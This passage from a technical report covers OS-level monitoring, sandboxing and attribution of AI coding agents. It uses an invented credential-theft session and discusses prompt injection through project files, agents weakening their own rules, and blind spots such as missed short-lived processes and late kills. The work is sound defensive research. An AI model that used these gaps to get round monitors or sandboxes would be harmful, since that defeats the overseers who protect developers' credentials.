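Older kernels support fewer of these restrictions. Salaün's sample code drops any that the running kernel doesn't support, and if the kernel has no Landlock at all, the sample continues without it. This is sensible for an application that has to run on any kernel, but two laptops with the same sandbox settings can have different protection. The session record should therefore include both the restrictions the company configured and the ones that took effect.

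According to Salaün, if Linux's audit system is on, the kernel by default logs the requests Landlock refuses. It does not log the requests Landlock permits, so a company that also wants a record of those needs eBPF or another monitor.

### macOS

On a Mac, security products use Apple's Endpoint Security framework. A product registers as a client and subscribes to specific kinds of event. *Building a Firewall ...via Endpoint Security!?* (Wardle, 2026) explains that events often come in pairs. A notify event reports an operation, while an authorise event holds the operation until the client allows or denies it. If the client denied the script's attempt to open the credentials file, the script could not read it.

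Some operations have only the notify version. Elastic pointed out in an older post that a client cannot refuse an individual write. To prevent the write, it has to deny write access when the program opens the file, before anyone knows what the program will write.

Network connections used to require a separate and more complicated mechanism. In macOS 26.4, Wardle noticed several new events that Apple had not documented, so he subscribed to them and examined the raw data. When he ran `curl google.com`, an authorise event arrived before the connection, with both the name google.com and the numeric address. He got his firewall, LuLu, to work with this event but did not release that version, because Apple could change an undocumented event at any time. The server's name would help an analyst, and Linux's `connect` call contains only the address.

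The program has to wait while the client decides, so Apple sets a deadline. Wardle measured a deadline of 15 seconds for the new network event. The system may terminate a client that misses a deadline, and Apple's *deadline* adds that repeated misses can stop the client from connecting to the framework again. Fifteen seconds is ample time to apply a rule, but too short to get a decision from a developer who is away from the computer.

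macOS 27 has a version of the framework that suits agents better. Apple's *es_new_descendants_client(_:_:)* describes a client that watches only its own process and everything below it in the process tree. It doesn't need administrator rights or the user's privacy approval, though its developer still needs Apple's permission to use the framework. In *New EndpointSecurity helper functions*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple security engineer wrote that the company mainly intends it for agents, as a way to create "dynamic sandboxes". These clients can also extend the deadline, so a harness can pause a file access while it asks the developer. The engineer's justification is that a client could already suspend or kill its own descendants, and that no critical system service will ever be among them.

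A client can also choose whether the system allows or denies an operation when the client misses the deadline, so a company should check whether its product fails open or closed, as it would with a hook.

As Apple defines it, the client receives authorise events for its descendants but only notify events for itself. If the harness is the client, it can stop `scripts/setup.js` from opening the credentials file, but it can only log reads by a built-in tool that runs inside its own process. A small supervisor program that starts the harness and acts as the client in its place could stop both kinds of read.

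Apple is also changing the permissions that users give to whole applications. International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* reports that in November 2026 Apple was testing a version of macOS 27.3 that warns users more plainly before they grant an app Full Disk Access and encourages them to share particular folders instead. Users can also make an app ask each time. Apps that already have full access keep it. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* reports that Apple acted after a columnist found that Meta's Muse app could read his messages, although he thought he had refused permission. Meta maintained that he must have agreed. With these permissions, the user decides once about an application, whereas an Endpoint Security client can decide about each file.

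### Windows and the 2024 outage

Security products for Windows have traditionally combined three mechanisms. A file-system filter is a driver that file requests pass through on their way to the disk, and it can block them. A process callback is a driver function that the kernel calls when a process is about to start, and the driver can cancel the start. Event Tracing for Windows provides a stream of events about processes, files and connections, but a product cannot use it to block anything. In the invented session, the callback would receive the command `node scripts/setup.js`, and the filter would receive the request for the credentials file.

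Filters and callbacks run inside the kernel, where a memory error in a driver can crash the whole computer instead of just one program. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to the data its product uses to recognise malware. Its driver failed when it processed the update, and computers crashed and restarted repeatedly. OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026) cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 percent of Windows machines, but many of them belonged to companies that run critical services.

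Microsoft met the main security suppliers that September to look for an alternative. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft announced in *What's next* (2026) that its Windows endpoint security platform was generally available on Windows 11. Security products can use it to run their critical protections as ordinary programs, while Microsoft's code handles the work in the kernel. CrowdStrike is among the suppliers that worked on it.

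The platform's first version covers files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the system's internal objects, according to ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11*. In supported cases, a security product can ask Windows to block an operation. Network connections are not listed, so a product could use the platform to block the script's access to the credentials but would need another tool to stop the upload. Windows also has a way to recover if a security product or one of its rules causes problems during startup.

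Suppliers will take time to move out of the kernel, and some will keep their drivers for now. As ilSoftware.it notes, a security program outside the kernel can still hang, slow the machine down or apply a bad rule. A rule that blocked Node from accessing any files would stop a company's JavaScript developers from working even if no computer crashed.

The operating system's own code can fail too. Apple moved other companies' security tools out of its kernel years ago and gave them Endpoint Security instead. Wardle found that a client could crash the Mac by subscribing to an event number that did not exist. Apple fixed the fault in macOS 26.4.

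A company that already runs an EDR product has accepted some of this risk. A second privileged product just for agents would increase it, so the company has reason to check first what its existing product can do.

### Refusing an operation or killing the process

Product descriptions often use "block" to mean two different things. A control may refuse the operation, so the file stays closed or the connection never starts. Or a monitor may detect an operation that breaks a rule and kill the process. The second method is easier to build because the check can run slowly without delaying the operation, but some harm may occur before the monitor kills the process.

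Suppose a monitor kills process 4127 when the script opens the credentials file. In the invented session, the data left about a second later, so a quick kill would probably prevent the upload, although the script would already have read the key. If the monitor reacts only to the connection, it has much less time. Setting up encryption with the server often takes only tens of milliseconds, and the 2,310 bytes then fit into two ordinary network packets. A monitor that sends its events to a central server for analysis would almost certainly be too late.

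Killing the process may not stop a deletion. A single system call deletes a file, and the kernel may finish that call before an eBPF program's kill takes effect. Refusing a call prevents that step, but the refusal can still come late if the agent has already made changes that depended on that step.

Killing a process also leaves its children running unless the monitor kills them too, and may leave a half-written file behind. The harness gets a failed command and perhaps no explanation, and the model may well run the command again. After a refusal, the script receives an error that it may handle or print, and the test run continues.

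The record should therefore show which of the two happened. For a kill, it should also list what the process did before it was killed, because an analyst who sees only "blocked" in a console could leave a stolen key in use.

Killing a process is still useful as a backup to blocking. macOS 27 lets administrators deny a particular program and shut down any copies that are already running, according to Apple Must's *WWDC*. A company could use this to withdraw an agent it no longer trusts. In November 2026 Sysdig released AI Defense, which blocks actions that break a company's policy before they run and kills the process if one gets through, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*.

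### Sandboxes and NVIDIA's guidance

Most of the mechanisms described so far can decide on each request as it arrives. With a sandbox, the company or the harness decides in advance which folders and servers a process may reach. The kernel then applies that decision to the process and everything it starts, without having to wait for a policy server to respond.

In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published guidance on which limits matter most. The team starts from prompt injection. It argues in NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that controls in the agent's software are not enough, because coding agents write and run new code as a matter of course, and the software cannot see or control what happens once it has handed over to another process. It considers three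 limits mandatory:

- **Network connections.** Sandboxed processes may contact only known servers unless a person approves the connection. Otherwise an attacker could send out source code and keys, or control the machine from outside.
- **Writes outside the workspace.** The workspace is the project folder the agent is working in. Some files elsewhere in the home folder run automatically, for instance when the developer opens a terminal, so a change to one could take effect later and outside the sandbox.
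- **Writes to the agent's configuration.** The agent may not change its own hooks, MCP server settings or instruction files, even inside the workspace. Hooks and MCP servers often start outside the sandbox, and a planted setting in a shared project can reach every colleague who copies it.

NVIDIA's team is strictest about the third limit. It wants no approval prompt, so that only a developer can change the file, and only by hand. This is somewhat less convenient, because developers sometimes ask agents to set up hooks for them, but it protects the controls described in the previous section from the agent they are supposed to check.

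The team recommends, but does not require, restricting reads outside the workspace. With only the three mandatory limits, `scripts/setup.js` could still open the credentials file. The kernel or a proxy would stop it from sending the key to an unknown server, but the key could still end up in the test output, which the harness sends to the model's supplier. A company that wants to protect its credentials should therefore restrict reads as well.

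The other recommendations include running the whole code editor, with its hooks and MCP servers, in the sandbox and giving the sandbox its own kernel in a virtual machine. An ordinary sandbox shares the laptop's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a process escape. The team also suggests supplying passwords and keys only where a task needs them. A test could then receive a short-lived key for a test account, and the script would find no valuable file.

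Not every job fits a fixed list, so NVIDIA proposes applying the rules in tiers. A company first bans access to its most sensitive files, and no user can override the ban. The agent may read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. The rules then allow specific exceptions, such as reading one key that a tool needs. They block every other action unless the developer approves it case by case.

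The team doesn't accept approvals that cover all later uses, and it worries that developers who see too many prompts will stop reading them. The tiers are supposed to make prompts rare. If they work, `npm test` can always run without a prompt, because its safety no longer depends on someone judging the command from those two words.

But suppose the billing test does need to log in to a cloud service, so the company adds an exception for the credentials file. Any script that `npm test` starts can now read that file, including one from a malicious package. If the sandbox allows connections only to the cloud provider's login service and the package server, the test can still log in, but an upload to 203.0.113.25 fails.

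NVIDIA's team bases its advice on experience and does not report how many attacks the three limits stopped in tests or how much ordinary work they disrupted. The reasoning is still persuasive, particularly because each limit prevents a whole class of outcomes without anyone having to recognise an attack.

### What agents and EDR products provide

The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex leave some tools and commands outside, so neither matches NVIDIA's recommendation to put the whole editor and its helpers inside. A company that relies on these sandboxes should run a few real commands, including its usual test command, to see which ones run inside.

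EDR suppliers are adding agent-specific features to software that already monitors processes. CrowdStrike (2026) announced Falcon Guardian, a product that finds agents on Windows and Mac computers, blocks those the company has not approved, and connects a user's prompt and the resulting tool calls to the system actions that follow. An analyst with the alert from the invented session would want that connection. The announcement gives no figures for how often the product connects prompts and tool calls to the correct system actions.

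Sysdig's AI Defense likewise monitors both the harness and the kernel. Help Net Security reports that the company's early data suggest about seven processes at the kernel level for each action an agent logs. This figure comes from the supplier's own product and was published without the number of sessions or the kinds of work involved. The session that Hernández and Lo Prete captured averaged about 13 requests to start a program per pass through the loop. The two figures measure slightly different things, since one pass can contain several actions and some requests fail. On either figure, the agent's log seems to omit most of the programs that ran, though the ratio will depend heavily on the task. Reading a file with a built-in tool may start no process, while building a large project can start thousands.

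Sysdig's product also takes into account what a credential allows. In its announcement, the company treats reading a key for a test environment as noise and reading a key with administrator access to production as an incident. The kernel would record both as a process opening a file, so the product has to get information about the keys from somewhere else, such as the customer's cloud accounts.

### What the kernel cannot judge

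A kernel rule can prevent any process under an agent from opening the credentials file, but it cannot determine whether a particular test should open the file for a given request.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, published in February 2026 by Errico, an independent researcher, builds a specification for agent security around this difference. It sorts actions into four groups. Some are always forbidden, such as sending data to a known malicious address. Others are normally allowed but wrong in context, as when an agent reads customer records and then emails an outsider. A third group is normally denied but right in context, such as deleting database records when the user has asked the agent to clean up test data. In the last group, there isn't enough information to decide, and the system should hold the action until there is.

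Errico compares four places to enforce these decisions: a gateway between the agent and its tools, code inside the agent's software, the kernel, and the supplier's own service. He rates the kernel as the hardest to bypass, because a program can avoid it only by breaking the kernel or running somewhere the monitor does not cover. He also rates it lowest for identifying what an action means. At that level, an email to a customer appears as `connect` and `write` calls, and encrypted traffic is normally unreadable.

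Errico concludes that kernel monitoring alone can enforce the first group of rules well, the second poorly, and the third not at all. A product that works only in the kernel therefore cannot meet his specification, and he recommends using kernel monitoring as a backup to a control that has access to the user's request. He bases these ratings on his judgement of designs and does not test them on working systems.

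For example, the database deleted at PocketOS was at a hosting company, so the kernel on the machine running the agent would probably have detected a program making an encrypted connection to a service PocketOS used every day. Blocking that service would also have stopped the developers' normal work. The hosting company was better placed to refuse the request or ask for confirmation, because it knew the request would delete a production database.

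A program in the kernel can block an action because of an earlier one. For example, it can record that process 4127 opened the credentials file and block the process's next connection for that reason, without needing the user's request or the model's reasoning. Errico argues that the kernel has no access to the session's context, which is true of the request and the reasoning but less convincing for sequences of actions. Researchers have explored rules that cover more than one action in two systems, ActPlane and Tether.

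He is right that information about an action's purpose has to come from outside the kernel. In the invented session, a kernel rule would have to treat a real cloud login and a theft the same way. For a key that administers production, refusing both may be acceptable, even if that occasionally breaks a test. For less sensitive files, the company will want to know which request and tool call led to process 4127 before it decides, and the kernel's own records contain neither.

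## How can a system event be traced to the agent action behind it?

In the record of the invented session, the operating system's entry for process 4120 was "linked to c1", the tool call for `npm test`. The harness reports which command the model requested, and the kernel reports which programs ran. Separate software has to link the two, and it can link them incorrectly.

### Two records without a shared identifier

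An analyst can match a system event to an agent action by comparing the command text and times in the kernel's record with those in Claude Code's telemetry. The telemetry sends an event when a tool finishes. According to Anthropic's list of fields, this event includes the full command and a tool-call identifier when the detail setting is on, but no process number. The kernel's record has the process number, the parent process and the program's arguments, but no tool-call identifier. Matching by text and time works well for a single command on a quiet machine, but less well when five subagents are all running `npm test`.

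The simplest remedy is to put the same identifier in both records. Claude Code can partly do this through tracing, a beta feature that is off by default. With tracing on, every shell command inherits `TRACEPARENT`, an environment variable that identifies the running tool call. A monitor that read this variable as each process started could tie process 4120 to c1. It could usually tie process 4127 to c1 too, because programs normally pass their environment variables to the programs they start. However, any program can drop or change the variable, and a company that routes its model traffic through its own gateway has to enable it separately. The research tools AgentSight, ExecWeave and AgentLoupe can work with agents that pass on no such identifier.

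### AgentSight: matching model traffic to system events

AgentSight collects both records from outside the harness. Model traffic is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the read and write functions of the harness's encryption library. There it copies each request before encryption and each reply after decryption. Other probes record when the agent or its descendant processes start a program, open a file or connect to a server.

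Zheng and colleagues match the two streams using three signals:

- **Process tree.** The event comes from the agent or from a process below it.
- **Time.** The event follows a model reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Shared arguments.** A filename, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

In the invented session, all three signals should connect process 4120 to c1 if the harness starts the command promptly. The later steps match less well. The script opens the credentials file about two seconds after the tool call and contacts 203.0.113.25 a second later, and the model's reply contains neither the file path nor the address. Only the process tree connects these steps to c1. That is probably enough here, but Zheng and colleagues don't explain how AgentSight weighs the signals when they disagree.

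AgentSight then gives the combined trace to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. In the staged attack that began with a README file, the second model gave the trace a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its task. This result comes from a single attack, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how many harmless sessions the second model would flag or how often the matching stage links the wrong events.

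In tests with Claude Code, AgentSight added an average of 2.9 percent to the time taken by three programming tasks, each run three times with AgentSight and three times without. The increase was 3.4 percent for exploring a code repository, 4.9 percent for writing code and 0.4 percent for compiling. Model response times vary from run to run, so three runs are too few to measure such small differences precisely.

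AgentSight's probes need Linux and administrator rights, although the agent can run as an ordinary user. Without those rights, the live view falls back on process snapshots and the agent's own session files, according to Zheng and colleagues' documentation for version 1.0.29. AgentSight also relies on session files on Macs and Windows machines. The harness writes those files, so they can't serve as an outside check on it. An analyst therefore needs to know which mode produced a record. AgentSight cannot trace Cursor through eBPF, partly because Cursor's encryption code is inside its own program files. The saved records may contain prompts, replies and file paths, so they need the same protection as other full-content logs.

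### ExecWeave: one match or none

ExecWeave is more cautious. It takes the commands from the agent's software and the processes from the operating system, and it links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits. Wong and Chen write the rule as a function:

*φ*(*s*) = *r* if *K*(*s*) = {*r*}; otherwise *φ*(*s*) = ⊥

Here *s* is a command that the agent's software reported, and *K*(*s*) is the set of observed processes that fit *s*. If *K*(*s*) is empty or contains more than one process, ExecWeave makes no link, written as ⊥.

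To fill *K*(*s*), ExecWeave searches for matching processes from the time of the command until the tool call finishes, the next command begins or three seconds pass, whichever comes first. A process fits if its program matches the one in the command or if it has exactly the same arguments. ExecWeave scores each link between 0.80 and 0.95 according to the type of evidence behind it. The score is not a probability, and ExecWeave never uses it to choose between two candidates.

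ExecWeave also grades the evidence for each link in its records:

| Grade | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|
| A | A system call that the record ties to a process as its cause |
| B | A process from a periodic snapshot, also with a causal tie |
| C | An event during the session with no causal tie to a process |
| D | An inference, such as the match between a command and a process |
| U | Missing or insufficient evidence |

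A finding that rests on several links gets the grade of the weakest one. In the invented session, the fact that process 4127 opened the credentials file could get an A. The claim that tool call c1 led to this also depends on the inferred link between c1 and process 4120, so it gets a D. The grades don't measure how serious an event is, and a D finding might well involve a stolen production key.

The rule works only as well as the list of observed processes. ExecWeave's portable collector, which runs on Linux, macOS and Windows, takes snapshots of the running processes at regular intervals. This is called polling, and it misses any process that starts and ends between two snapshots. Wong and Chen tested the collector on Linux by starting short-lived processes at varying moments, with 30 runs for each setting. Some of the results were:

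| Typical life of the process | Polling interval | Runs in which the collector saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

If snapshots came at regular intervals, the chance of catching a process would be its lifetime divided by the interval, capped at 1. For a 16-millisecond process and a 20-millisecond interval, that is about 80 percent, but the collector caught only 60 percent. Delays in scheduling the collector may explain part of the shortfall, since Wong and Chen note that such delays can lengthen the blind period.

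The setup script in the invented session ran for about a second, so even slow polling would probably have caught it. Such polling could easily have missed a small helper program that only copied a file.

A missed process can also produce a wrong link that looks sound. Suppose two subagents run `git status` in different folders a few milliseconds apart, and both processes start just after the second command, but the collector records only the first subagent's process. ExecWeave then finds exactly one candidate for the second subagent's command and links the command to that wrong process, with a score of at least 0.80. Wong and Chen deliberately produced this kind of error by removing the true process from a test stream and leaving one wrong process that fit. They also found that a much simpler rule, based only on the program's path, did as well as the full matching procedure on their test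 cases, so they don't claim that the full procedure is more accurate.

On Linux, ExecWeave can instead use strace, which traces system calls as they happen. This avoids the gaps between snapshots and links file accesses and connections to specific processes, whereas the portable collector cannot determine which process changed a file. An eBPF program that runs at every process start would also catch processes that start and exit between snapshots, although a monitor can still lose events, for example when its buffer is full.

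In Wong and Chen's tests, the portable collector added a median of 408.8 percent to the running time of a very short task, 85.2 percent to a medium one and 62.3 percent to a long one. The typical short run grew from 0.09 to 0.47 seconds, and the typical long run from 4.1 to 6.7 seconds. Starting and stopping the collector accounts for some of the time added to the short run, but can't explain the 2.6 seconds added to the long one.

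These tasks did little except handle files and start processes. AgentSight's 2.9 percent comes from sessions that include time spent waiting for the model, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. ExecWeave would probably slow an agent session less than it slowed these tasks. Wong and Chen also ran ExecWeave once with a real agent framework and a local model, and it linked all three agent references to the observed process. They used that run to check that the parts worked together and did not time it.

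### Labels that outlast the agent

AgentSight and ExecWeave both match records after the events have happened. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, attach a label at the time of the action and let it travel with the files and connections the agent touches. AgentLoupe reads model traffic at the encryption library, as AgentSight does. When an agent sends a new prompt, an eBPF program gives the sending process a fresh number as its label. The label then spreads in four ways:

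1. A new process inherits the label of the process that started it.
2. When a labelled process writes to a file, the file gets the label.
3. A process that later opens or runs the file takes on the file's label.
4. A labelled process marks the sockets it uses, which are its ends of network connections, and a process that receives data through a marked socket takes on the label.

The labels let an analyst trace effects that occur after the agent exits. In the first of two case studies, an agent left a script that the system's scheduler ran later, and the script opened a network connection. In the second, one session wrote a harmful instruction into a project file, and an agent in a later session read it and ran an unwanted command. In both cases, the label on the file led back to the earlier exchanges with the model.

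A process tree could not have shown either link, because neither the scheduler nor the later session descends from the original agent. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would miss both links for this reason and because the delays far exceed its time window. Their argument is convincing, but they have not yet run the two tools side by side on such cases.

The label doesn't always identify a single exchange with the model. In the scheduler case, five exchanges belonged to the same chain, so an analyst would still need their times or text to find the one that produced the script.

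AgentLoupe added 4.5 percent to the time taken to explore a repository, 8.0 percent to writing code and 7.7 percent to compiling, averaged over five runs of each task. On the same tasks, AgentSight added 4.5, 2.5 and 1.7 percent, an average of 2.9 percent, which matches the average Zheng and colleagues reported. With label spreading switched off, AgentLoupe added 1.7, 3.1 and −0.1 percent. Monitoring cannot speed up compiling, so the negative figure gives a rough idea of the noise in these measurements.

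Bao and colleagues have not measured how often a label spreads where it shouldn't or fails to spread where it should. In the invented session, the agent edits `src/invoice.js`. If the developer then opens that file in an ordinary text editor, the editor takes on the label, and so might every file the developer saves that afternoon. To limit this, AgentLoupe starts a new label for each prompt and refuses to replace a newer label with an older one or one from another session, though it still logs the refused transfer. Users can also exclude certain programs or files and let labels expire, at the risk of losing real links.

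A simpler tool marks processes and files without reading the model's traffic. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, give every process and file a mark *m* that is either 0 or 1. Whenever *u* affects *v*, for example because process *u* writes to file *v*, the tool updates the mark:

*m*(*v*) ← *m*(*v*) or *m*(*u*)

A mark can therefore spread, but it cannot return to 0 while the process or file entry exists in the kernel's memory. It shows that the process or file came from a monitored agent, but not which prompt led to it.

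In the test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated program read it later. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in every run, with 30 runs for each of its two storage designs on each of two machines. Cui and colleagues set up the scenario to produce a known chain, so the result shows that the tool is repeatable but is weak evidence of its accuracy on unfamiliar sessions. Agent-Warden added 0.2 to 3.5 percent to the running time of an artificial workload of process starts and file operations.

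Agent-Warden links too much by design. When a marked process exits, Agent-Warden marks its parent, even if the parent never used the result. The marks on files also disappear when the machine restarts or when the kernel runs short of memory and discards file entries. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in kernel memory too, so a restart would presumably clear them unless another program had saved them. Either tool could then miss an effect that occurs days later, even though delayed effects are the main reason for using labels.

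### The invented session under each method

No one has run the three main tools on the same session, but their designs suggest what each would report about the invented one.

| Question | AgentSight | ExecWeave | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did tool call c1 start process 4120? | Yes, if all three signals agree | Yes, with grade D, if no other observed process fits | Process 4120 has the label of request r1 |
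| Did c1 lead to the upload? | Yes, through the process tree | Yes, with grade D, if the collector caught the connection | The connection has the label of r1 |
| Did an agent change `scripts/setup.js` in an earlier session? | No link | No link | A link to the earlier prompt, if the file still has its label |
| Was the upload a theft? | Opinion of a second language model | No answer | Opinion of a second language model |

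The biggest difference is that AgentLoupe could link the process to an earlier session. If an agent changed `scripts/setup.js` last week while AgentLoupe was running, the file would still have last week's label when process 4127 opened it. AgentLoupe would keep the newer label on the process and log a link to the old one, so the analyst could read the earlier exchange and look for a prompt injection. A file with no label would be harder to interpret, because a person might have changed it, or an agent might have changed it before the laptop last restarted.

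None of the tools can show from these events that the key left the laptop. A process that reads a file and then sends data may have sent something else, as Wong and Chen point out. A second language model might help an analyst decide which alerts to read first, but it could just as easily misclassify a real cloud login.

### When a gap is better than a link

Suppose another agent on the same laptop was logging in to a cloud service with the developer's approval, and the monitor wrongly linked the upload to that agent. The analyst would find an approved request that explained the connection and would probably close the alert, leaving a stolen key in use. If the monitor had marked the source as "unknown", the analyst would have kept looking. A wrong link can also lead people to blame the wrong developer, since they tend to treat a link between an agent and an event as proof of responsibility.

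But a tool that makes no link whenever two processes look alike may help little during a busy session. If a wrong link is ten times as harmful as a missing one, a tool should make a link only when it has more than a 90 percent chance of being right. None of the three projects has measured how often its links are right in real sessions. Wong and Chen tested their matching rule on artificial event streams, and Bao and colleagues leave measuring the accuracy of their links to future work.

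The better choice also depends on what the analyst is doing. AgentLoupe's broad labels suit a search for leads, where a false link may waste only a few minutes of reading. ExecWeave's rule, used with a collector that doesn't rely on polling, is better for deciding which agent caused the damage or whose credentials to revoke. In either case, the session record should include how the monitor made each link, so that nobody later mistakes an inference for an observation.

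### Where local records end

All of these tools observe only the machine they run on. If an agent calls a remote MCP server, local records can show the request and the connection, but not which programs the server ran or which files it changed. AgentLoupe's labels stay in the laptop's kernel, so they can't follow data to another machine.

An action can be traced further only if the remote service logs an identifier that also appears in the local record. According to Anthropic, when tracing is on, Claude Code by default sends its trace identifier with requests to MCP servers over HTTP, the web's standard protocol. A server operator who logs the identifier could match the server's work to the tool call, but the company would depend on the operator to keep and share the log. In the invented session, the script contacted the server directly, so Claude Code would not have added an identifier to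 the upload. The local records would show the address, the port and the 2,310 bytes, but only the server's owner could say what happened to the data after that.

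## Can rules cover a sequence of actions and the flow of data?

An analyst who links process 4127 to a tool call learns where the upload came from, but only after the data has left. The company mainly wants to stop a process from reading the key and then sending data to an unknown recipient. Each action can be legitimate alone, so a rule that prevents the upload has to consider them together.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, illustrate the problem with a short example. An agent can read `data/servers.csv`, a company's sensitive inventory. The user allows the agent to check the inventory locally and to upload harmless status reports to GitHub, but the inventory itself must not leave. The agent then proposes three commands:

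1. Upload `scratch/report.txt` to GitHub.
2. Copy the inventory over `scratch/report.txt`.
3. Upload `scratch/report.txt` to GitHub.

Because the two upload commands are identical, a rule that checks only the command must either allow both, which leaks the inventory, or refuse both, which blocks a harmless report.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control solves this by labeling data and passing the label on whenever the data moves. These labels determine what a program may do next, unlike the labels in AgentLoupe (Bao et al.), which record which prompt an effect came from.

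Write *σ*(*f*) for the label of file *f*. The simplified example has two labels, Public and Sensitive, with Sensitive the stricter. Two rules are enough:

- Allow an upload of *f* only if *σ*(*f*) = Public.
- After a copy from *a* to *b*, set *σ*(*b*) = *σ*(*a*).

The inventory starts as Sensitive and the report as Public.

| Step | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
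| 1. Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow, because the copy stays on the machine | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the label carries over each time and the same rule stops the upload. A different report, copied from a public template, remains Public, so the agent can upload it.

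A control could instead search a log of past events. Sistla and colleagues tried to write the rule for Dogwood, an Amazon tool that works this way. One rule can forbid uploading a file that the agent copied from the inventory, but it misses a copy of a copy. That needs a second rule, and each longer chain needs another. With *m* kinds of copying action and chains of up to *k* copies, the number of patterns is *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ. Three kinds of action and chains of up to four copies give 120 patterns. A broad rule against uploading anything written after the agent read the inventory would catch every chain, but it would also block the report made from the public template.

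### How often projects need such rules

Many software projects keep written instructions for agents in files called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the lead author of AgentSight, examined 84 of these files from 64 popular public repositories. Language models split the files into 2,116 statements. They classified 1,361 as policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent might do, and the rest as descriptions of the project. People checked a sample of 100 statements.

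| What a control would have to check | Share of the 1,361 policies | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before a change |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables |
| A single system event | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| Several events together | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

The last three rows add up to the 83 percent of policies that Zheng and colleagues call observable by the system. This figure overstates what a kernel control can cover, because the largest group requires reading file contents. Their system, ActPlane, covers only the last two rows, or 45 percent. Rules about several events are a minority, but 81 percent of the repositories had at least one.

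Most of the observable policies also omit details that a rule needs. For example, "Run the tests" can't become a rule until someone knows that the test command is `npm test`. Of the 1,127 observable policies, 64.2 percent required knowledge of the project and another 9.4 percent required knowledge of the current task, such as whether the user had approved an update. The combined share was 73.6 percent overall and 95 percent for policies about several events. A security team therefore can't write most of these rules once for the whole company.

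The sample is weighted towards recent projects about AI agents, and many of the instructions are more about tidy development than security. A ban on uploading credentials requires less local knowledge, since cloud credentials are usually stored in a standard location.

### ActPlane's rules and labels

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent should write many of the detailed rules, because it already reads the project. In their test, a Codex agent turned all 607 policies in the last two rows into rules that ActPlane's compiler accepted, at about 2.8 cents each. The compiler checks only that a rule is well formed, not whether it matches the instruction, which mattered in the later tests.

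Adapted to the invented project, one of their examples would look like this:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule tests-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
    since write "**/*.js"
    because "Run npm test, then commit."
```

The first line gives the label AGENT to any process that runs Claude Code. The rule applies when a process with that label starts `git commit`, unless `npm test` has finished successfully since the last change to a JavaScript file. An agent therefore can't rely on a test run from before its latest edit. The last line is the explanation the agent receives.

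Here the effect is `kill`, which ends the process once the operation has begun. A rule can also use `block`, which prevents the operation from starting, or `notify`, which lets it proceed and sends the agent a message. Two-thirds of the clauses in the 607 translated policies only notify.

ActPlane runs in the Linux kernel through eBPF. Each process, file and network endpoint can carry up to 64 labels, which spread much as AgentLoupe's do. Labels accumulate and don't expire. If an object has a label, data from the labelled source may have reached it.

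In the invented session, the company could label both the agent and the credentials file. Processes 4120 and 4127 would inherit the agent's label when they started, and process 4127 would gain the credentials label when it read the file. A rule could then block connections from any process with both labels, except to the cloud provider's login service. This would allow the login but stop the upload to 203.0.113.25.

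An agent that writes rules might also try to loosen them. ActPlane prevents this with nested domains, each covering a process and its descendants:

policy(*D*) = policy(parent of *D*) + rules added in *D*

An agent can add restrictions for itself and its subagents but cannot remove or weaken a rule it inherited. A checker in the kernel tests each addition. For example, if an inherited rule makes an exception for a certain label, the checker rejects any new rule that would create that label. Only rules loaded before the agent starts have this protection. Rules the agent writes for itself help it follow instructions but offer little security if an attacker controls the agent.

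*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes a more formal way to build such rules, using a compiler that turns a rule about a sequence of events into an eBPF program. The compiler rejects any rule that depends on preventing an event the kernel can only observe, so the administrator discovers the mistake before relying on the rule.

### Tool-level and system-level checks compared

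Zheng and colleagues tested whether ActPlane catches violations that tool-level checks miss. For each of 38 rules from their study, they had an agent write five traces, which are scripted pieces of agent work in a real repository. Two traces obeyed the rule, though some of the compliant ones looked like violations. The other three broke it, one directly through a tool call, one through a script written earlier, and one through a harmless-looking file that triggered the forbidden action. This gave 190 traces, 76 compliant and 114 in violation.

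A live agent continued each trace for up to five steps, and a language model judged the outcome. The control was scored as correct on a violating trace only if it detected the violation and the agent then complied, and on a compliant trace if it didn't wrongly interfere.

| Method | Correct outcomes | Violations put right, of 114 | Compliant traces left alone, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judges each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 48 |
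| Text patterns on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES, which labels data at the tool-call level | 48.9% | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 58 |

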